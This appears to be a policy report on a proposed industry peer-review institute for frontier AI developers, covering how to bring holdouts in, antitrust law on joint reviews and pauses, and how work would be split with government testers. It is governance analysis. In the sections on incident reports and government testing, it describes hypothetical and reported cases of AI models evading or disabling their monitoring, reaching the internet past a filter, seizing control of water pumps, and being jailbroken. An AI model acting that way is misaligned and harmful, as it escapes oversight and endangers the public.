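Insurance has the best record of bringing in reluctant companies. Camacho reports that insurers also refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor at all, so a start-up that needs insurance has a reason to follow them even if it dislikes the institute. Frontier AI developers will face little of this pressure unless lawmakers adopt something like Trout's insurance mandate.

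Pressure through government purchasing, which Thomas suggested, could start sooner, but the present administration has shown little interest in it. Public Citizen complains that the administration gave Musk's Grok access to confidential Pentagon records after Grok had produced many fake sexual images of people without their consent.

Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to developers that won't accept reviews. This would hurt start-ups most and hardly affect Meta or SpaceXAI, which have large data centres of their own. It would also let Google, a founder of SAFA, cut off its rivals.

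Large customers could take the less drastic step of requiring a recent review before they sign a contract. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments has good reason to ask for one. But Visa and Capital One are already partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, so buyers may not all favour SAFA's approach. Users who download free weights may also have no contract with the developer in which to require a review.

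Of these measures, only a legal duty could reliably influence a rich company that can do without insurance and government business. The law could require every frontier developer to undergo a review and accept the institute's as one way to comply, so that no developer would have to join a body run by its competitors. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent, since Morris told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. The obstacle is that Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI, according to Duball.

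Lawsuits could help in the meantime. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. If courts began to treat refusing reviews as evidence of carelessness, holdouts' lawyers might advise them to join.

These levers would work badly on a Chinese developer with few American customers. Axios reports that Altman's plan for an international forum would use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. But the Forum's members already cooperate to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, so they are unlikely to exchange visiting engineers with those companies. Sharing warnings about accidents would be a more realistic start.

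### Rules that small developers could not afford

Stronger pressure to join makes it more important that the rules are fair. Li Jia reports that some people worry SAFA would become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers little say in its standards. Fixed costs are part of the problem. If meeting the criteria took $5 million of staff time a year, that would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 25 per cent for one earning $20 million.

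Some membership criteria would exclude open-weight developers whatever their budget. A rule that nobody may copy a model's weights without permission makes sense for a closed model, but an open-weight developer would break it by releasing the weights. A fairer criterion would require developers to test the model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them, and to delay the release if the results were alarming.

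Driving open models out could also make people less safe. During the Hugging Face incident, closed AI tools blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions, according to Nvidia. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, but this is a good example.

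Charging fees by size, as INPO does, would lower them for small developers, but an institute with few members could come to depend on its largest one. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it could survive the loss of almost any of them. If an AI institute had a budget of $20 million and one developer earned half of its members' combined revenue, that developer would pay $10 million and could cripple the institute by leaving. Capping each member's fee at a quarter of the budget would reduce this risk. Lower fees would not reduce the staff time in the earlier example.

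Setting duties by capability would help small developers more. A developer whose models fell well below the threshold would have no duties beyond a short test, while one near it might report incidents and host a brief visit. Full reviews would apply only to the most capable models. Having several tiers would also give developers less reason to keep their models just below a single threshold.

Outside seats on the board are less reliable because a single open-source representative on a board of 15 could lose every contested vote. The institute could instead require a majority of its independent directors to approve any criterion that a competent open-weight developer couldn't meet, after seeing an estimate of what the criterion would cost.

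A developer that loses such a vote or fails a review needs a way to appeal. Without a supervisor like the SEC to hear appeals, SAFA would need a panel of outsiders whose decisions it agreed in advance to accept. Otherwise, a rejected applicant might turn to antitrust law. The panel would have to be quick, because a developer that releases a model every three months would miss two launches during a six-month appeal. The institute should let the release go ahead while the panel decides, unless its reviewers have found evidence of serious danger, in which case it should ask for a delay.

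## What antitrust law allows

A developer that fails a review or loses its membership could sue the institute under antitrust law, which limits the agreements competitors can make. Most of what peer reviewers do is probably lawful if the institute is careful. An agreement between developers to delay their models is much riskier, and nearly all public argument about AI and antitrust in 2026 has been about such agreements.

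### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means a court won't consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Two developers that agreed to charge $30 a month for their chatbots would break the law even if they spent the extra money on safety. If they worked together to build a test of their models' biological weapons abilities, a court would consider how the test affected competition.

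Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only where there is an agreement. Felstead, whose 2025 paper is the fullest treatment of how antitrust rules apply to AI safety, points out that a developer can pause its own work without breaking Section 1. Courts also don't treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof that they agreed on it.

Informal assurances from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) don't make an agreement legally safe, because state attorneys general and anyone the agreement injures can also enforce the law. Private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, so if an illegal agreement cost ten million subscribers $12 each, the companies could owe $360 million.

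### Safety as a defence, and standards as a weapon

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended a rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry can't exempt itself by arguing that competition makes its work dangerous.

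In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks AI developers might do a little better, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers. But he doubts a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out whether they would.

A peer-review institute needs this defence less, since reviewers can ask a developer to fix its monitoring without asking anyone to compete less. If someone challenged the institute, its best argument would be that reviews improve products and help customers judge them. Adopting INPO's secrecy would weaken the claim about helping customers, because they would not see the grades.

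Two other Supreme Court cases are closer to the institute's work. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model code. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The steel pipe makers claimed the protection that companies have when they lobby government together. The Court rejected that claim because the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to keep a competitor out.

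In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer sued over a gas industry association's seal of approval. It alleged that the association had twice refused to approve its burner after unfair tests partly controlled by its rivals, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead.

Both cases involved real safety questions, since badly chosen pipes and burners can start fires. The companies got into trouble for using the safety body against a competitor.

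### What Congress already protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and to organisations that develop standards. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC in advance, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would reduce the $360 million in the earlier example to $120 million.

Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that designed safety tests together or exchanged technical benchmarks. But it protects only people who carry out a joint venture under a contract, so it wouldn't cover a quick call between two security engineers. It also excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a member's products or divide up a market, and exchanges of price and cost information that the research doesn't need. It probably wouldn't cover a joint pause.

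The protection for standards bodies applies only if the organisation is open, balances the interests of those affected, works by consensus and offers an appeal. A closed group of three developers would have trouble meeting these conditions. Even when a body qualifies, the statute protects the organisation but not its participating companies, so SAFA's founders could still face the usual triple damages.

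### Six activities, ranked by legal risk

Felstead's 2025 paper covers incident reports, standards and pauses in some detail, but not ratings or expulsion. The ranking below is a judgement that extends his analysis with the court cases. A badly designed version of a low-risk activity could be riskier than a careful version of the activity ranked below it.

| Risk | Activity | Main legal danger | Useful precaution |
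|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Sharing incident reports | A report could reveal prices or launch plans | Leave out commercial details |
| 2 | Setting common criteria | Members could write criteria that shut out a rival's technology | Open drafting, published reasons, an appeal |
| 3 | Visiting a rival | Reviewers could learn about unreleased products | Review past releases; keep sales and product staff off the team |
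| 4 | Issuing ratings | An unfair grade could cost a rival its customers or insurance | A fixed method and graders with no stake in the result |
| 5 | Expelling a member | The developer could lose something it needs to compete | Written reasons, a hearing, another way to get what it lost |
| 6 (highest) | Agreeing to delay a model | A court could treat the delay as a restriction of output, illegal per se | Let each developer decide alone, or have a law require the delay |

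Felstead doesn't expect incident reports to raise serious antitrust concerns. For example, a developer can explain that an agent reached the internet because somebody had switched off a filter, so that competitors can check their own filters, without revealing when its next model will go on sale.

**Common criteria.** Courts usually judge industry standards by the rule of reason. The danger is a repeat of the steel makers' vote, for example if developers of closed models wrote a criterion that no open-weight model could meet. A criterion can also hide an agreement on output. Requiring that someone who can delay a release read the test results governs how a developer makes a decision, but requiring members to wait 60 days after testing before they release a model restricts what all of them can sell and when, even if the rule is listed as a safety criterion.

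Visits between companies can expose sensitive information that helps them coordinate even if they never agree to anything. If a visiting engineer learned that a rival would launch a cheaper model in March, the engineer's employer could delay a price cut until then. The precautions that protect trade secrets would also reduce this risk, and reviewing last year's launch would reveal much less of this information than reviewing next month's.

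**Ratings.** Honest criticism of a competitor's safety practices isn't illegal. *Radiant Burners* becomes relevant when rivals influence the grades and other companies refuse to deal with anyone graded badly. An institute that gave its grades only to chief executives would run little risk of this. Grades that insurers or cloud companies acted on would do more to improve safety, but they would also be more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

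In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal, but suggested it could be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something members needed to compete. Expulsion from a discussion group would be unlikely to meet either condition. In the fullest version of the institute, though, an expelled developer would lose its insurance and could no longer operate legally. That is the strongest sanction anyone has suggested for an AI institute, and the one most likely to bring a lawsuit. The institute could reduce the risk by letting the insurer accept an equally thorough review from another reviewer.

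### Why a joint delay is so much riskier

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed plan for a joint delay in 2023. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger. Felstead goes through four versions of the plan:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
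- If the developers sign a contract to pause, a court could condemn it per se.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, they have a better case for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, which looks a lot like a joint restriction.
- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

In his 2026 article, Felstead argues that a pause works only if developers commit to it, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats, but that these same features would prove to a court that they had an agreement.

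A peer-review institute could drift into the auditor version. Suppose reviewers find that OpenAI's new model can evade its monitoring. They can tell OpenAI, and OpenAI can decide to hold the model back. But if the institute's rules also required Google to hold back a similar model, the review would become a joint pause. SAFA would be unwise to adopt Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown without a law permitting it.

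Reviewers who want a member to delay a launch can report what they found and recommend more testing. Having a board of rival chief executives vote on whether a competitor may release its product would be much riskier under antitrust law. If the institute thinks a release is dangerous and the developer won't delay it, the institute should go to the government, as INPO reportedly did with the NRC.

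European law reaches similar results by a different route. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, except those that bring technical or economic progress, share the benefits with consumers, restrict no more than they need to and leave real competition in place. Under the European Commission's guidelines, standards are generally acceptable if anyone can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to comply. A general exemption also covers joint research, but not between competitors with a combined market share above 25 per cent, which the leading AI developers would probably exceed.

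### The 2026 dispute over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

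The response from Washington was mostly hostile. Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out and that the exemption made the request even more suspicious. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

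The administration has been just as blunt, calling AI companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging," from the business slang "moat" for whatever protects a company from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, and describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

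Some members of Congress had been more sympathetic. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). That effort began well before Amodei's essay, when the main worries were foreign theft and cyberattacks.

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly answered Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida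 and California.

The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and four executives making similar public statements isn't obviously one. Amodei's request for a waiver also suggests he thought the real negotiations hadn't started. But rivals can make an illegal deal without a signed contract, and a public proposal followed by public acceptances gives the plaintiffs at least the start of an argument. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the case.

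Amodei did ask in September for outside teams with access like an employee's, but Ferguson, Hawley and the plaintiffs were all objecting to something other than peer review. The lawsuit would therefore be a weak reason for a developer to keep reviewers out. Ferguson's suspicion does partly apply to peer review, because a few large companies could write review criteria that small developers can't afford to meet.

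### A safe harbour, guidance or no change

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is the leading proposal for a statutory safe harbour, a law that protects companies that meet its conditions. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would let companies share information or help each other with six kinds of risk, including dangerous weapons, stolen models and the loss of human control. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department.

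The bill would help peer reviewers quite a lot, though it never mentions peer review. Its definition of assistance includes personnel, so lending an engineer to examine how a competitor guards its model weights would probably qualify. A general review of how well a company is managed might not, since almost the whole purpose would have to be addressing one of the six dangers. The section on information and assistance doesn't permit exchanges of prices and costs, or boycotts, so the bill would do little to protect an institute that expelled a member.

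Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and stop their staff from using what they learned for other purposes. They would have to notify the Justice Department of a delay, but they wouldn't need its approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn why new models were late. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger.

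Representative Bob Latta's earlier version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), was stricter about this. The FTC would have received the notice too, and companies would have lost their protection if either agency determined they weren't acting in good faith. The Senate bill leaves the FTC out and gives that decision to a court.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the best case for the bill, though its authors helped shape the bill. They argue that company lawyers can't safely let researchers call a competitor when they find a problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, had been cautious even about discussing how to spot foreign companies copying their models, and hadn't discussed how to stop it. Cybersecurity offers a good precedent. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said they didn't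 consider antitrust an obstacle to sharing information about cyber threats, but companies were still nervous, and Congress passed an exemption the following year.

It is hard to tell how much of the reluctance is about the law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, says that once companies have legal protection "they lose the excuse for staying silent", in a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

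The second option is guidance from the antitrust agencies. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they began asking the public what should replace them, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. Several groups, including the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), asked for guidance specifically on AI safety. The agencies had not issued any by August.

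Bringing back the old guidelines wouldn't be enough. Under them, regulators would leave joint research alone if at least three independent efforts could compete with it. If five of six frontier developers joined an institute, only one would remain outside it to compete.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered questions about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case to argue that antitrust agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all.

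The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so their answers are only a rough guide to what antitrust specialists think. It also didn't ask them about peer review. The most closely related answer came from a respondent who saw no need for an exemption and suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

Others would leave antitrust law unchanged. Some of the Chamber's experts think courts can already tell honest cooperation from collusion, and one would rather have the government regulate AI directly. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

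Guidance alone looks too weak to protect a joint slowdown. It doesn't bind state officials or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs filed the September lawsuit. Developers that want to delay their models together should wait for a statute that allows it or, better still, one that specifies when they must stop.

Peer review doesn't need to wait for a change in antitrust law. An institute's founders could write down its rules and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 it gave a favourable answer to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted to help energy companies share information about cyber threats. Just Security objects that these letters often take months. That delay is a serious problem for researchers who have found a new way to attack a model, but it matters less for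 an institute, which would take months to set up anyway.

A business review letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop a rejected developer from suing, but the department's questions would probably expose weak points in the institute's rules before a plaintiff did. The founders could first ask about incident reports, criteria and visits to examine past releases, then request a second letter on ratings and expulsion.

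A public supervisor could protect the institute further. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal per se, because Congress had given the SEC the job of supervising those rates. SAFA's founders have reportedly chosen to start without a supervisor, so they can't count on the same treatment.

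## How work would be divided with government testing institutes

If government testers and industry reviewers both examine a developer, they may ask for the same records twice, or each may assume the other has checked something that neither has. INPO and the NRC handle these problems with a written agreement. AI developers could copy much of it, but CAISI, the government's AI testing office, is far weaker than the NRC.

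### How INPO and the NRC share the work

Under American tax law, INPO is a charity that "relieves the burden of Government", according to its chapter in the NRC's 2026 national report. But it doesn't replace the NRC, and executives from the two meet every year to discuss how their work differs.

The agreement gives the NRC some of the operating data that INPO collects, so plants don't have to report it twice. The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) is an older, more detailed version. The two sides have since replaced it, and the version in use in 2023 dated from December 2022, according to the NRC's Miller in *Coordination Meeting on Training–Related Issues*. The table combines the 2026 account with the 2007 text.

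| Work | INPO | NRC | How they connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Judges plants against standards of excellence | Enforces federal rules | NRC staff can watch INPO visits if the plant's owner agrees |
| Training | Evaluates programmes for an independent accrediting board | Examines reactor operators and inspects training when necessary | The NRC nominates some of the board's members and observes its meetings |
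| Events | Analyses reports from plants and tells members what to fix | Investigates serious incidents and publishes warnings | Staff discuss recent events, and INPO suggests experts for NRC investigations |

INPO's reports are more open to the regulator, the NRC, than to the public. In 2007 INPO expected plants to let NRC inspectors read its evaluations on site, and NRC managers could read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC planned to cut inspections that duplicated INPO's. But it couldn't withhold a safety warning solely because INPO had already sent one to its members.

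If an operator ignores INPO, the NRC usually leaves it to INPO to press the company. Under the 2007 text of their agreement, the NRC would pursue an INPO finding only if it involved a significant safety problem and the NRC had no reasonable alternative. The agreement wasn't legally binding, so the NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required.

INPO treats violations of federal rules differently. It first alerts the utility's managers so that they can report the violation themselves. If they don't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. An AI institute could adopt the same procedure, so members would know in advance when confidentiality ends. But it would have less to report, because few federal rules apply to how AI developers work.

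### What the public AI institutes can do

CAISI tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The administration dismissed one CAISI director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, later resigned, and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking for an explanation since August.

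It is also unclear who is in charge of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the adviser and the director to help manage CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that the closer connection will bring CAISI more influence and money.

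CAISI needs the money because its budget is only $10 million a year. At market salaries of about $1 million, that would pay for ten good AI engineers, with nothing left for computers. Paying for the $400,000 of model access that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face incident would take 4 per cent of CAISI's annual budget.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money. It has tested models before release by agreement with their developers. It publishes some results, and also Inspect, a free set of software tools for testing models. In November 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had released the model to the public about four weeks before these results came out.

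Most of this work depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, but no federal law requires any developer to do so. California's SB 53 goes further on disclosure but doesn't require a government test before release. Under that law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

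### One finding under three arrangements

Suppose testers discover, three weeks before a launch, that a model can switch off the software that monitors it and then take control of a water company's pumps. The table shows what would happen after this finding under three ways of dividing the work, assuming American law does not change.

| | Government tests models; peers review organisations | Industry body tests; government audits it | Government keeps only national-security tests |
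|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovers it | CAISI | The industry body | CAISI finds the attack on the pumps; the industry body finds the monitoring failure |
| Who learns at once | The developer and CAISI | The developer and the industry body | The developer learns everything; each tester knows its own part |
| Who learns later | Peer reviewers, if the developer or CAISI tells them | Government auditors | Peer reviewers, who may not see the classified details |
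| Who can stop the release | The developer, or officials using a power such as export controls | The developer, unless the industry body alerts officials in time | The developer, or officials if the attack alone alarms them enough |

**Government would test the system, and peers would review the company.** CAISI would describe the attack to the developer, which would try to fix the monitoring and send back a new version for testing. Peer reviewers would examine how the company had handled the warning. They might ask why its own tests had missed the problem, or whether anyone had tried to keep the launch date after CAISI's warning. If they found that managers had known about the weakness and hidden it from CAISI, the institute could follow INPO's procedure and give the company a short time to report it before the institute reported it instead.

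This arrangement is the closest to the nuclear one, and it keeps companies from deciding whether a competitor can release a model. Its main weakness is that CAISI might not have enough staff to test every important model in time.

**The industry body tests and government audits.** An industry body could probably pay for more testers, but officials might hear about the pumps too late. If auditors repeated the tests on one model in five, chosen at random, they would have an 80 per cent chance of skipping this one, and might find the problem months later in the industry body's files. A rule requiring the body to report every serious finding within 24 hours would fix much of this. The body could also refuse to approve the model, but while membership is voluntary, the developer could leave and launch it anyway. An agreement among members not to release any model that failed could raise antitrust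 problems.

**Government keeps only national-security tests.** This would concentrate CAISI's small budget on attacks and weapons, where officials have secret information that companies lack. Demis Hassabis's plan is fairly close to this. In the example, though, CAISI might assume that the developer could detect and stop an attack on the pumps, while the industry's testers might treat the monitoring failure as a software fault. The two parts of the finding are much more alarming together, so the two groups would need at least one person who could read both reports.

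Officials can already try to delay a release, as they did with export controls in June 2026, but they have no reliable procedure for doing so. The federal bills would create such a procedure. Until a bill passes, the best of the three options seems to be for CAISI to test models and for peers to review organisations, because the government would learn of a serious danger while it still had time to act.

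### The Council on Foreign Relations' design

Nguyen and colleagues, whose July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations considers the design of a FINRA-style body, would divide the work differently. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at CAISI's parent agency. The article raises five unresolved questions:

- How can a body stay independent of the companies that pay for it? Public members of its board may help, but their own interests can change over time.
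- Who should see findings that would be useful to a foreign enemy?
- Why would other governments accept an American body funded by American companies, and why would the public trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality?
- How can the body guarantee its access to models and find enough skilled testers?
- How much confidence should anyone have in the results while the science of testing is immature?

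The article mainly recommends separating three jobs that proposals often combine. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define what counts as safe and tested. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. One suggestion is to pair RAND's knowledge of national security with the Center for Democracy and Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

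SAFA would fail the first of these conditions because its founders would finance the group that writes their standards and decides who can audit them. Li Jia describes an unsettled argument over whether SAFA should add its own tests to CAISI's.

Separating the jobs would largely resolve that argument. SAFA could pay for test software and computing that CAISI, the British institute and non-profits could all use, and let them run the tests. This would ease CAISI's shortage of money without making SAFA a competitor. Some overlap would still be useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, and shared tools would make it easier to see why their results differed.

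Nguyen and colleagues don't want any money from an AI company to influence the standards. That rule is probably too strict, because it would seem to exclude engineers employed by AI companies from drafting criteria, and a peer-review institute needs those engineers. Nguyen and colleagues also don't identify who would pay instead. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies can't withhold the money when they dislike a rule. A compulsory fee collected by government would give AI developers much less influence than voluntary contributions to SAFA.

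### Classified findings

Test results can be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a model took over the pumps would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Finance offers little guidance here, since, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, no FINRA examination has produced a national-security secret.

The proposal includes three levels of disclosure. The public would see a rating, such as "high risk of cyberattack". The developer would learn which safeguard had failed. Only people with security clearances would see the exact method of attack. A small cleared group within the intelligence agencies would help testers understand real threats but wouldn't write the tests.

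Peer reviewers from other companies would normally see only the rating, but they could still check when the developer received the warning, who read it and whether the company postponed the launch. At least one permanent member of the institute's staff should have a security clearance, though, to confirm that the company had fixed the right problem.

Information would probably flow mostly towards the government. Under the 2007 nuclear agreement, INPO gave the NRC confidential documents, but the NRC generally couldn't give INPO anything it was withholding from the public. If the government followed the same rule for AI, one developer might repeat a mistake that officials had already seen at another. Officials could reduce this risk by issuing a warning that omits the company's name and the technical details.

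Nguyen and colleagues want to define the levels before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify ever more when nobody has set limits. CAISI's silence since the summer makes this more urgent, though nobody has shown that secrecy rules caused it. Intelligence officials are also gaining influence over AI policy. In October the White House gave a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). One useful limit would be to declassify each finding after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless an official gave a specific reason to keep it secret.

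### Whether an industry body would weaken the public ones

SAFA could easily outbid CAISI for testers. If CAISI had 30 testers and SAFA hired the best six, CAISI would lose a fifth of its testers and probably more than a fifth of its ability. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to SAFA, already advises CAISI. Nguyen and colleagues propose paying for students' training in return for public service, and adopting conflict-of-interest rules so that testing becomes a career rather than a step towards a job at a developer. These measures would help eventually, but SAFA hopes to open within months.

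Government might also decide that it needs fewer testers of its own. The NRC's recent cuts to inspections may be an example, but it isn't clear that INPO's work contributed to them. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with others from 2025 and a plan for security inspections, reduce its baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the industry's improved performance, new technology, an act of Congress and a presidential order, but doesn't mention INPO.

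INPO may still have made the cuts easier to defend. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) lists it among the contributors to the plants' good safety record. The law firm also describes a cut that looks risky. The NRC is scaling back its inspection of whether plants find and correct their own problems, which had produced more findings than any other inspection procedure. It used to send four people every two years and will now send two every three years, or two-thirds fewer inspectors a year.

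The NRC is keeping two resident inspectors at every operating plant. CAISI has no comparable staffing minimum, and a White House that prefers self-policing could point to SAFA as a reason not to expand CAISI. Congress could protect CAISI by giving it a job SAFA can't do for itself, such as repeating a random sample of the industry's tests every year and publishing how often the results differed.
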